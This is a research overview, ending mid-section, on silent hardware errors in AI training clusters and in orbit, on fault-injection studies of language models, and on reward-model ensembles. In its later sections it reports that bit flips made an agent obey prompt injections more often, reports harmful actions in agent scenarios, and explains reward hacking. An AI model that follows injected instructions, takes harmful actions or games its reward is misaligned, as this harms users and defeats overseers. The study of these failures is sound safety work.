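The defects were hard to detect. One GPU produced errors in standard 32-bit arithmetic but none in 16-bit arithmetic. Another produced errors of less than a thousandth, which later calculations can easily mask. Temperatures, clock speeds and error counts from protected memory looked normal. Some GPUs failed every time Zheng and colleagues repeated the workload that had first revealed the defect, while others failed as rarely as once in 100 million attempts.

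Engineers can lose weeks to such a chip because its errors look like software bugs. In one case, ByteDance started ten training runs from the same checkpoint on the same machines. The loss jumped in the first two runs, but the next two went normally. It jumped again in at least four later runs, each time at a different point. A software bug would usually appear at the same point, so the engineers began to suspect the hardware.

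Zheng and colleagues built a diagnostic system, SDCHunter, for these situations. It divides the cluster into two halves, loads the same checkpoint into both, and gives them the same training data. It then compares short fingerprints of the numbers that pass between groups of GPUs. If the halves disagree and it is unclear which is wrong, a third set of machines repeats the work, and the set that differs from the other two is at fault. This is triple modular redundancy, but ByteDance uses it only when something looks wrong. The replay covers fewer than 100 training steps, and training can resume within an hour without the suspect machines. Engineers then identify the faulty GPU offline.

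The comparison works only if healthy machines produce results that are identical to the last bit, which they normally do not. Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. ByteDance therefore fixes the order in which its machines combine numbers, both in normal training and during a replay. This changed the time per training step by less than 0.01%.

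SDCHunter has found 40 defective GPUs, whereas standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective ones. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that SDCHunter would fail if every replica were corrupted in the same way, but they consider this unlikely because GPU defects are rare and independent. Independence is a much safer assumption for worn-out circuits than for separately written programs, since programmers who approach a problem in the same way may make the same mistakes.

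### Why thousands of chips are not thousands of voters

In normal training, no two GPUs do the same job, so even in a cluster of 10,000 the healthy GPUs can't outvote a faulty one. SDCHunter therefore has to rearrange the cluster before it can take a vote.

The 10,000 GPUs could form 100 groups of 100. Within a group, each GPU handles a different part of the model, so one GPU's results can't be used to check another's. Each group holds a complete copy of the model but processes different text, so two groups can correctly compute different changes to the same weight. One might compute an increase of 0.02 and another a decrease of 0.01. The system averages the changes from all 100 groups, and every group applies that average to its copy.

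One bad value can greatly distort an average. If one group produces 10²⁰ instead of 0.02, the average is about 10¹⁸, whatever the other 99 groups produce. A median would exclude the bad value, but it would also change what the model learns from healthy groups whose values correctly differ. A small error is harder to notice. If the faulty group produces 0.03 instead of 0.02, the average shifts by only 0.0001, and the error looks like normal variation. In both cases, all 100 copies of the model still match after the update.

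For this kind of work, adding GPUs makes an error more likely. At the rate ByteDance observed, a single GPU would have an incident about once in 220 years, but a cluster of 10,000 would have one every eight days. That is close to the intervals Meta and Google reported for Llama 3 and Gemini.

The groups could serve as real voters if several of them processed the same text. But the cluster would then train on only half as much text in the same time with two groups per text, and a third as much with three. ByteDance accepts this slowdown only for the short replays in SDCHunter.

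AEGIS does compare checksum mismatches across groups during normal training. The groups' proposals should differ, but the small mismatches caused by rounding should be similar in size. At the end of each step, AEGIS looks for a GPU whose mismatch is far above the 90th percentile among its counterparts, for example a million times higher. It issued 21 warnings. Eleven were about GPUs that engineers later confirmed as faulty, and six were about a single suspicious GPU whose fault no test could reproduce. At least three were probably false alarms from early in training, when unusual numbers are common.

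Copies of the weights made after an error can protect against later damage, but undoing the error requires a checkpoint saved before it happened. To choose a checkpoint that is old enough, engineers have to find out when the error happened. Zheng and colleagues observed that wrong values inside a faulty GPU can appear long before the loss changes noticeably, so a checkpoint saved just before the loss jumped may already contain the damage.

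### How radiation changes a bit

Healthy chips can also produce errors if radiation hits them. A chip represents each bit by a small electric charge or voltage. When a fast particle, such as a proton, passes through the silicon, it knocks electrons loose along its path. If a circuit collects enough of that stray charge, a 0 can turn into a 1, or a 1 into a 0. This is called a soft error, and it doesn't damage the circuit.

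Radiation also does slower damage, as charge builds up in a chip's insulating layers over the years and degrades the chip. Engineers measure this exposure in rads, a unit of absorbed radiation.

Soft errors are too rare in normal conditions to measure quickly, so engineers place chips in a particle beam and count the errors as the dose builds up. They then estimate the error rate for the much weaker radiation the chips will receive in use. *Computer Architecture Today* notes that this approach worked well for soft errors, but that silent errors from defects have several causes, each with its own unknown rate. Beam tests also do not reproduce the wear from a year of use.

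### AI chips in orbit

Radiation is much stronger in orbit, where Google hopes eventually to run AI data centres on solar-powered satellites through a project called Suncatcher. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, tested Trillium, a Google AI chip of the type called a tensor processing unit (TPU), in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis. They estimate that a shielded chip in the planned orbit would absorb about 150 rad of radiation a year. The weakest beam delivered about 2 rad a minute, so a minute of testing gave the chip about the same dose as five days in orbit.

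The chips tolerated more than the roughly 750 rad expected over the planned five-year mission. The main memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rad, and the other tests ran correctly up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose tried.

Soft errors were common, however. While the TPU ran a transformer, it produced a silent error about once every 17 rad, or about nine a year for each chip in orbit. Most of these errors came from the arithmetic circuits and the small memory next to them. The main memory has an error-correcting code, which detected an error it couldn't repair about once every 44 rad. Such an error stops the job, but the system reports it.

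The expected rate in orbit is far higher than the rates that Meta and ByteDance recorded on the ground:

| Source of the figure | Chip-hours per silent error | Average time between errors on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 training run | 3.5 million | 14 days |
| AEGIS at ByteDance | 1.9 million | 8 days |
| TPU in orbit, estimated from the beam test | 1,000 | 6 minutes |

The comparison is rough because the chips are different and the beam test checked results more closely than anyone can in a real training run. But these differences can't easily explain a roughly 2,000-fold gap.

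Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that a TPU in orbit giving one answer per second would produce a silent error in roughly one of every three million answers. They consider this rate probably acceptable for running a finished model, but say the effect on training needs further study. If thousands of chips combined their results at every step, an error could reach all of them every few minutes.

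Voting suits this problem well when the model is finished. Three satellites could each answer the same question, and particles would rarely hit two of them during the same answer. By the formula for three independent units, the vote would fail about once in three trillion answers. A solar storm could raise the error rate on all the satellites at once. If it raised the rate a thousandfold, a single chip would err in about one answer in 3,000, and the vote would fail in about one in three million. The vote would then fail a million times more often than in calm conditions, but only about as often as a single chip errs in calm conditions.

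*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rejects radiation-resistant chips for this purpose because they are expensive, slower and several generations behind. It recommends error-correcting codes, or detecting errors and recovering from them. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) proposes several layers of protection, including codes for memory, repeated or diverse computation for critical steps, and regular checkpoints. It also suggests adjusting the amount of checking to the risk in each part of the orbit. For example, a satellite could use three-way voting only where radiation is strong. It notes that a reliable AI chip is not enough, because radiation can also corrupt the operating system, the stored data or the program that schedules the work.

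*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller beam test that supports that warning. An image-recognition network running on a programmable chip had both outages and silently wrong outputs. One group of nine faults occurred under a beam 4 cm wide, which also hit the memory and other parts of the circuit board, but not under a 2 cm beam centred on the chip. Three AI chips that share one board or one memory could therefore all fail from a single hit.

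Google has begun to test its estimates in space. On 1 October 2026 it launched a prototype satellite with four TPUs, partly to see how they cope with radiation (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). By the end of the month, one of the TPUs had produced its first AI response (Beals, 2026, *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*). If these chips respond to radiation like the one tested in the beam, the four together should produce about 35 silent errors in a year, enough to show whether the estimate is roughly right.

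### Soft errors compared with permanent defects

On the ground, radiation seems to cause few of the silent errors that get past existing protection. Every incident that AEGIS confirmed came from a permanent defect, and Lei and colleagues could reproduce each one on the same GPU. Errors recurred after anywhere from seconds to days. One GPU passed every test after a restart, but the same fault returned a month later, so an error that disappears is not necessarily a soft error.

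AEGIS could also have confirmed a soft error, because repeating the calculation would have given a different result. It found none in 35 million GPU-hours. If detectable soft errors occurred once every 12 million GPU-hours on average, AEGIS would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one. The true rate of soft errors could be higher, because AEGIS checked only some calculations and can miss small errors.

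Radiation probably causes a larger share of all flipped bits than of the silent errors. Error-correcting codes repair most single flips in memory, and nobody counts the repaired flips as incidents. Arithmetic circuits have much less of this protection, so the remaining errors come mostly from them. Zheng and colleagues also found that memory was not the source of the errors in their cases, so the flipped memory bit that AEGIS detected is an exception.

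The two kinds of error need different forms of redundancy. After a soft error, the same chip can repeat the calculation, because the second attempt will almost certainly be right. A defective chip may repeat its mistake, so another chip has to check the result, and engineers then have to take the defective one out of service. A technician can do that easily in a data centre but not in orbit, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest launching spare chips from the start.

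## Experiments that put hardware errors into language models

Silent errors occur in a large training cluster every week or two. To learn how these errors affect the model, researchers either train on machines known to be faulty or use fault injection, which means deliberately adding errors to a running system.

### Training on faulty machines

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's tests for silent errors. Some had begun to fail only after being used in training. The researchers paired each machine with a healthy one, fixed the order of every calculation and trained identical models on both, so any difference between the two models had to come from the faulty hardware.

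In one type of calculation, the worst machine produced wrong values almost 3% of the time, while three others made no errors in the same test. Some wrong values were off by a factor of more than 100. Even so, the total error in a gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size.

When Ma and colleagues trained models from scratch, every faulty machine had nearly the same loss as the healthy machine it was paired with, but their weights drifted steadily apart. One faulty machine made no errors for the first 450 steps, and then its weights quickly moved away from those of the healthy machine. The weights drifted at similar speeds on most machines, even though the error rates were very different. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors mainly start the drift by slightly changing the path of training, and ordinary training then widens the gap.

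A model with different weights is not necessarily worse. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, the model trained on the healthy machine answered 90.8% correctly, and nearly all the models trained on faulty machines scored within about a percentage point of that. Where hardware errors changed the answers, they usually changed about 5% of them, less than the 6.7% changed by shuffling the training data differently on a healthy machine.

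On one machine, however, the loss jumped near the end of training, and the finished model got every question wrong. The loss also jumped on two other machines, but early enough for training to recover.

Detecting these errors was difficult. Ma and colleagues could not catch them reliably with checksums on matrix multiplication, one of the methods in AEGIS. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that the defects were outside the circuits that multiply matrices. One machine made errors at every step when the researchers compared results once per step, but very few when they compared every part of the calculation, probably because the extra comparisons reduced the load on the chips.

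Ma and colleagues recommend using a spare group of machines to repeat the work of a different group at each step and compare gradients with it. In a cluster of 100 groups, the spare adds 1% to the hardware. If it takes the groups in turn, it checks each one only once every 100 steps, so it could easily miss an intermittent error.

### Which errors fade and which persist

Because researchers can't choose when a faulty machine will fail, they inject errors at times and places they choose. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits during matrix multiplications while training small models. Computers store the numbers involved as a sign, an exponent that sets the size, and a few significant digits, much like scientific notation. Only flips in the exponent measurably affected the loss. The lack of a noticeable effect from sign flips fits the earlier point that flipping the sign of an intermediate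 result does not reverse what the model is learning.

The damage also depended on how often faults occurred. Without faults, a model with 60 million weights reached a loss of 4.30 after 1,000 steps. Faults in one step out of 1,000 left the loss unchanged, and faults in one out of 100 raised it to 4.33. Faults in every step raised it to 7.38, because training had no fault-free steps in which to recover.

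Errors in the forward pass mostly caused brief disturbances, but errors in the backward pass did more lasting harm because they corrupt the gradient that changes the weights. Some of these errors raised the size of the gradient from about 2 to as much as 10¹⁹. Training software normally shrinks any gradient that is too large, which prevented most of the damage. But if the gradient's size is infinite, the software divides by infinity and reduces the whole gradient to zero. In a cluster that averages gradients, one faulty chip could therefore waste a training step for thousands of healthy ones.

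An error's immediate effect on the loss is a poor guide to its lasting effect. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted different parts of a transformer and measured the loss immediately afterwards and at the end of training. A transformer's "queries" and "keys" determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, and its "values" contain the information drawn. Errors in the values caused large jumps in the loss that soon faded. Errors in the queries and keys hardly changed the loss at first but left some of the largest differences at the end. The next stage of the calculation limits the size of these errors, which makes them hard to notice, but the model still draws on the wrong tokens and learns from the result.

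Permanent defects give training less time to recover. Tyagi and colleagues simulated defects in the design of an NVIDIA H100 GPU, recorded the patterns of wrong values that got past the chip's protection, and replayed them on one of 16 GPUs training a small model. They completed 7,664 training runs, of which 57% to 76%, depending on the model and number format, ended within 1% of the normal perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. Defects that produced an error in at most 1% of steps had no clear effect on perplexity, while those that produced errors in 5% or more could do serious harm.

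The number format changed how the other runs failed. The table shows the results for the smaller of the two models.

| Number format | Normal perplexity | Finished with changed perplexity | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (FP16) | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| 16-bit with a wider range (BF16) | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Engineers notice a crash and can restart from a checkpoint, but they may release a model that finished training in a damaged state. The 8-bit format is the safest of the three when judged by the risk of releasing a damaged model, although it looks worst if a crash counts the same as any other failure.

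Some of the damage also did not show up in perplexity. Tyagi and colleagues tested reading and reasoning in models whose perplexity had stayed near normal, and some scored lower than models trained without faults.

Injection experiments have given different results for the forward pass. Altenbernd and colleagues found it fairly robust, whereas Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in its outputs were among the most harmful. This may be partly because Tyagi's group replayed error patterns that could corrupt many values at once, while Altenbernd's group flipped a single bit in the inputs to selected multiplications. Tyagi's group also used 16 GPUs, and averaging across them diluted many of the errors injected into the weight gradients, whereas Altenbernd's group used only one GPU. A ranking of the most vulnerable parts may therefore not carry over to another setup.

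### Repairing a training run

Altenbernd and colleagues look for sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates and repeat any step that seems suspicious. To test this method, they injected faults about once every 100 steps into the two calculations where faults did the most harm. After 10,000 steps, the faults had raised the loss of a 60-million-weight model from 3.50 to 3.61, which set training back by 3,000 to 4,000 steps. With detection and repetition, the loss was 3.50. The method worked equally well for models with 350 million and 1.3 billion weights, and it slowed training by about 1%.

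The result is encouraging because these faults were far more frequent than real ones. However, the researchers switched the faults off while a step was repeated, whereas a permanent defect would still be present.

TrainSDC protects different parts of the calculation in different ways:

- It calculates queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results.
- It compares the size of other signals in the forward pass with the median across the other GPUs, and repeats the step if one GPU stands out.
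- In the backward pass, it multiplies all gradients by 2¹⁵ and divides them by the same number before updating the weights.

Multiplying gradients by 2¹⁵ makes errors less harmful without detecting them. Flipping one particular exponent bit multiplies a number by 65,536 if the bit was 0 and divides it by 65,536 if the bit was 1. In a gradient of about one millionth, this bit is 0, so a flip makes the gradient 65,536 times too large. The multiplication raises that gradient to about 0.03, where the same bit is 1, so a flip makes it 65,536 times too small. This does much less damage because it is almost the same as leaving out one gradient.

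Xia and colleagues tested their method on two models with about a billion weights or fewer, injecting errors at nearly every step. They also tried the method from Altenbernd and colleagues. These are the results for the larger model, Llama 3.2-1B:

| Protection | Increase in final loss, 10 values corrupted each time | Increase in final loss, 100,000 values corrupted each time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0172 | Training failed |
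| Altenbernd and colleagues | 0.0108 | 0.0054 |
| TrainSDC | About 0 | 0.0006 |

The older method prevented training from failing under the heavy faults but removed little more than a third of the damage from the light ones, probably because small errors cause no obvious jump. It also slowed training by 12% in this test, compared with 1.65% for TrainSDC (6.76% on the other model). Xia and colleagues were comparing their own method with a rival, and they too switched off the faults during repeated steps. Still, the comparison shows that repeating a step helps only if the error is detected.

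### How much damage a finished model can absorb

A finished model can't recover from errors through further training, so it depends on whatever spare capacity the network has. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the instructions that a GPU carries out while a model runs. Across six small models, a single flip caused a crash or changed the output 21.7% of the time, and eight flips did so 85.6% of the time. If each flip independently had a 21.7% chance of causing a failure, the expected rate for eight flips would be almost the same, about 86%. The models absorbed most single errors, but this tolerance gave them no extra protection as errors accumulated. Most of the failures were crashes, which are easy to notice.

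Damaged weights can produce less obvious failures. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped random bits in the weights of models solving mathematics and programming problems. At low error rates, most of the bad answers were fluent but contained faulty reasoning. As the rate rose, models working on mathematics began to mix languages or stop early, and at high rates they produced meaningless strings of tokens.

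In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested a network's spare capacity more directly. In each of 500 trials, they flipped about three in every 10,000 weight bits, or roughly 200,000 bits, in the main layers of OPT-125M, a small language model. Most of the damaged models still performed almost normally, but 26 collapsed, which Liu and Chen define as having a perplexity above 100, and the worst reached 6,442.

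Liu and Chen then searched some of the collapsed models and found individual bits that could cause the collapse on their own. The weights they traced all received the same internal signal, which reached about 6 while the surrounding signals stayed within about 0.2 of zero. An error in a weight that multiplies such a strong signal has an unusually large effect.

If every collapse came from a single critical bit, the 26 failures would imply about 180 critical bits among roughly 680 million. A random flip would then have about a one in four million chance of hitting one. The network has much spare capacity, but it is unevenly distributed, and a few bits have no backup.

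Larger models are not always safer. At the same error rate, Llama-2-7B collapsed in 0.1% of 1,000 trials and Qwen2.5-7B in 3.4%, although the two are about the same size.

Liu and Chen's remedy is to mix the strong signals with many weaker ones and adjust the weights to match. The network still calculates the same function, apart from rounding, but no single weight is as critical as before. None of the four models they tested this way collapsed in 1,000 trials. An existing defense called RADAR, which detects groups of damaged weights and suppresses them, made every model collapse in every trial. RADAR had no clean copy from which to restore the weights, and errors had spread to so many groups that suppressing them destroyed the network.

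### Faults in language-model agents

An agent uses a language model repeatedly to choose actions, such as sending a message or changing a setting. It may notice a mistake and correct it, or build on the mistake in later steps. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), Rubey, Coalson and colleagues studied 6,814 runs of agents based on three models with 27 to 30 billion weights. In each of more than 4,300 runs, they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight and left the damage in place throughout. They chose two bits because common memory protection can repair only one flipped bit.

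The runs covered 218 tasks from three benchmarks:

- HomeBench asks an agent to control devices in a smart home.
- AgentDojo gives an agent office-style tasks and adds prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in the material it reads.
- Agentic Misalignment puts an agent in situations where it could take a harmful action on its own initiative.

Most faults had little effect. On HomeBench, the accuracy of the main test model, Qwen3.6-27B, fell from 75.6% to 71.4%. The most obvious breakdown was a "token storm", in which the model repeats one token until it reaches its limit. On AgentDojo this happened in 1.3% to 11.3% of the faulty runs, depending on the model, and no agent recovered from it. Agents sometimes recovered from a badly formed command when they noticed that nothing had changed, or compared the command with the tool's instructions, and tried again.

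Some faults left the agent fluent but wrong. In Rubey and colleagues' examples, an agent misread a number, changed a transaction without justification, or reported a problem to the wrong person. These commands were correctly formed, so a filter that checks only the format would have passed them. Rubey and colleagues did not count how often such errors occurred.

The effects on safety-related behavior were mixed:

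| Model | Prompt injections that succeeded, without and with faults | Harmful actions, without and with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.7%, 32.5% | 33.3%, 42.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.6%, 3.0% | 5.6%, 3.4% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 51.3%, 49.7% | 5.6%, 4.5% |

Random faults hardly changed the average success of prompt injections. Harmful actions became more common in one model, by nine percentage points, and slightly less common in the other two. Chance may explain much of that increase. Qwen3.8-27B completed 57% of its AgentDojo tasks with faults and 51% without them, and random damage is unlikely to have made it more capable. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from ordinary variation between runs.

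The researchers took a two-bit fault that had already caused Qwen3.6-27B to obey a prompt injection and tested the same damaged model on all the AgentDojo tasks. Successful injections rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% on tasks that involved the messaging service Slack. The agent still completed its ordinary tasks about as often as before, so a two-bit fault can make an agent more vulnerable to prompt injection without making it visibly less competent. Because the researchers selected this fault for its effect, the result does not show how common such faults are, though the averages suggest that they are rare.

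### An error in the cached instructions

Someone who chooses which bits to flip can do far more damage than random flips do. Checking the weights against a trusted checksum detects changes to the stored copies, but not errors in the calculations or in other data the model uses. For example, to save time, the software processes a chatbot's system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives it) once and keeps the result in memory for later conversations. A flipped bit there can affect every conversation that uses the same instructions, even if the weights are intact.

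Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, injected flips of this kind into a system running the model Qwen3-8B. In one test, the instructions told a software company's assistant to decline requests for medical advice. The researchers picked 30 locations at random but chose which bit of a number to flip, avoiding those that tend to produce gibberish. For 11 of the 30 flips, the assistant refused a request as instructed but then added a medical claim, such as linking a stiff neck to the user's pillow or sleeping position. This happened in only 12 of 2,670 answers, all to the same two of the 89 requests.

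In the larger tests, nearly all the harm occurred on questions that the model sometimes got wrong even without a hardware fault. The bit flip mainly made already uncertain answers more likely to be wrong, so the resulting mistakes looked like ordinary ones.

It is hard to find the faulty copy by comparing answers, because healthy copies can also give different answers. A flip changed 17% of the answers to the medical requests, but processing the same requests in different batches on healthy hardware also changed 17%, without making any of them wrong. A voter that compares the copies' text would therefore raise many false alarms. Checking the memory itself worked much better. In earlier tests, Yamamoto and Matsuura stored a checksum with each block of processed instructions and verified it before use. This caught all 120 injected flips and raised no false alarms.

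### Whether a random error can create a new objective

None of these studies shows a random error giving a model a new, coherent objective. To show that, researchers would need a damaged model that remained competent and pursued the same unintended objective in many situations. The selected fault in Qwen3.6-27B comes closest, because the agent remained competent and became easier to manipulate across many tasks. But it followed whatever instructions the attacker had hidden rather than an objective of its own. The assistant that gave medical advice still began by refusing, so its flipped bit weakened a rule without replacing it.

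This is roughly what one would expect if a model's objective is spread over many weights. Random damage can easily weaken a behavior, but creating a new one would usually require many changes that fit together. This reasoning has limits, since the selected fault changed how an agent treated hostile instructions by altering two bits.

The studies also did not look for new objectives. They measured loss, accuracy, refusals and harmful actions in prepared scenarios, so they would have missed a new objective that left those scores unchanged.

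A hardware error could more plausibly change a model's objective during training than afterward, because further training can turn a small disturbance into a different but fully working network. In Hubinger and colleagues' maze example, an error might lead training to produce an agent that seeks red objects instead of one that seeks doors. Shuffling the training data might do the same. It changed Mistral-7B's answers at least as much as most of the faulty machines did, so hardware errors may add little to the existing risk. In either case, the loss would look normal and every copy of the finished agent would match.

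## Tests of voting among reward models

Developers could train several reward models and combine their scores, hoping that each makes different errors. Unlike comparing copies of a finished model, this could reveal a mistake that came from a reward model. Trying this is the most direct test of voting over a learned objective.

Reward models learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. These choices determine only the difference between the two answers' scores, so scores of 1 and 3 fit a comparison as well as 101 and 103. This doesn't matter for a single reward model, but it would distort a vote, because a model whose scores are all 100 points higher would never give the lowest score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero. Both models would then give scores near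 −1 and 1.

### Why hard training finds a reward model's errors

Developers use reward models in two main ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the software returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Both methods favor answers with high scores, whether the answers are good or the reward model overrates them. If a reward model greatly overrates one answer in 1,000, a batch of 1,000 answers has a 63% chance of containing at least one greatly overrated answer, which would probably get the highest score.

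Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from the known formula for the ideal result of such training. The probability of an answer *y* becomes proportional to

*p*₀(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/λ),

where *p*₀ is its original probability, *r* is its reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. An error in the reward therefore has an exponential effect. Suppose that the original model gives a certain bad answer once in 10,000 tries, and that the reward model scores it 5 when it deserves 0, like every other answer. With λ = 1, the trained model gives the bad answer 1.5% of the time. With λ = 0.5, it does so 69% of the time.

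Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it by replacing human raters with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores counted as the truth. Smaller reward models learned from its judgments. When a language model was trained to maximize a smaller model's score, its gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Larger language models did better overall but showed a similar amount of overoptimization.

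### Combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores of an ensemble, which is a group of models used together. The first takes the mean, and the second takes the lowest score. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the mean:

mean − *c* × variance,

where the variance measures how widely the scores are spread and *c* sets the size of the penalty. Here is an invented example with three reward models and *c* = 0.5:

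| Answer | Scores | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3, 2, 4 | 3 | 2 | 2.7 |
| Wrong, and one model overrates it | 9, 1, 2 | 4 | 1 | −2.3 |
| Wrong, and all three overrate it | 7, 8, 9 | 8 | 7 | 7.7 |

Between the first two answers, the mean selects the wrong one, while the other two rules select the correct one. All three rules rank the third answer first because the models agree about it.

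*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) treats the three rules as settings of a single one, in which an imagined adversary tries to lower an answer's reward by giving more weight to pessimistic estimates. The result is the mean if the adversary has no freedom to do this, and the lowest score if its freedom is unlimited. In between, if the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the result is exactly the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Choosing a rule therefore means assuming how wrong the models might be. Any caution comes from the spread of the scores, so the rules offer little protection when every model scores an answer too high by a similar amount.

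### The experiments of 2023

Coste and colleagues also used a gold reward model, with 7 billion weights, as the truth. They trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models, which started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data. The five differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the part that produces the score and the order of the training examples. In some experiments they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 25% of the pairs, to match roughly how often human raters disagree.

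For best-of-*n* sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% compared with a single reward model, and by about 75% when the labels contained errors. With those errors, the gold score eventually fell when the ensemble used the mean of its models' scores, but not when it used either of the two more cautious rules. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization on their own and prevented it when combined with a small drift penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. Four or five models seemed to be enough for an ensemble.

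These results are strong, but the design left out an important source of shared error. The labels came from the same gold model that later scored the results, and the added mistakes were random. Human raters can have a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, and every reward model trained on their choices could learn it.

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences for two of their three tasks, summarizing online posts and answering as a helpful assistant. The third task rewarded summaries that were consistent with the source text. They also varied the reward models at an earlier stage, by pretraining five language models from scratch at each of three sizes. Within each size, the models differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for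 each task and size.

On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For example, the largest ones agreed with human preferences about summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement. A test on ordinary data can therefore miss differences that matter once a language model is optimized for high scores.

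The researchers compared ensembles of five models that differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning with ensembles whose models differed only in fine-tuning. The win rates below are for the largest models on the summary task. They show how often a bigger reward model preferred the selected summary to one from the original language model.

| Reward used to select summaries | Win rate | Reduction in losses |
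|---|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% | – |
| Five models, different fine-tuning | 87.3% | 14% |
| Five models, different pretraining | 90.0% | 32% |

Pretraining the ensemble's members differently more than doubled the ensemble's benefit, but two-thirds of the losses remained. The judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. A second judge, which was not trained on that data, found more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

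Some errors occurred in every member of an ensemble. In the human preference data, about 8% of assistant answers were lists, among both preferred and rejected answers. After reinforcement learning with the ensemble, about half of the answers were lists. On the task that rewarded quality, summaries doubled in length, although people had only slightly preferred longer ones. On the task that rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances of error. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes answers far from the examples the reward models learned from, where all the models extrapolate wrongly in the same way, so the disagreement penalty doesn't detect the error.

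The two groups also differ on whether combining scores cautiously helps. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean usually did as well as any other method, and that taking the lowest score was worse overall. Coste and colleagues saw the clearest benefit from caution when they added random label errors, which probably made individual reward models err in different ways.

Pretraining several models takes a lot of computation, so developers have looked for ensembles that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attached three scoring parts to one shared network and got about the same gold score as with three separate reward models. Sharing the network saves much of that computation, but an error in it can affect all three scores.

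### Where the shared errors come from

Pretraining gives reward models preferences that their later training data may not remove. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama language models. They had the reward models score every possible one-token reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models based on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those based on Llama favored words about individual achievement and freedom.

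Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both families on identical preference data. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing, and it took about 100,000 preference pairs or more to largely remove it. In a test with a third family, Qwen, a gap remained even after that many pairs. Two models from another group, trained with a different method, still differed after more than 630,000 pairs.

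An ensemble built on one family would therefore have that family's bias. Mixing families could cancel some of it, which supports the finding that differences in pretraining matter. However, averaging two families fully corrects their biases only if these happen to fall on opposite sides of what people want, by similar amounts. Mixing also would not remove a bias that all the families share.

Preference data is another common source. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly swapped labels in a well-known dataset and trained two quite different reward models on the result. Swapping about 16% of the labels was enough to halve the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers for one model, and about 33% for the other. With half the labels swapped, the data contained no information about what people preferred, but the scores' correlation with answer length rose to 0.39, from 0.16 with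 clean labels. The experiment did not test an ensemble, but it shows how models could come to share an error that nobody put in the labels, by learning the same shortcut.

Suppose that a training process produces reward models independently, each with its own random errors, and that developers train a language model on the mean of *n* of them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that, as *n* increases, the result approaches what the developers would get by training on the average reward of all the models the process could produce. The remaining difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. A larger ensemble therefore approaches ideal training if that average equals the true reward, but approaches a biased result if the average is biased.

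In the earlier example with λ = 0.5, if only one of five reward models overrates the bad answer by 5, the mean overrates it by 1, and the trained model gives that answer about 0.07% of the time. If all five overrate it by 5, the trained model still gives it 69% of the time.

### What disagreement can reveal

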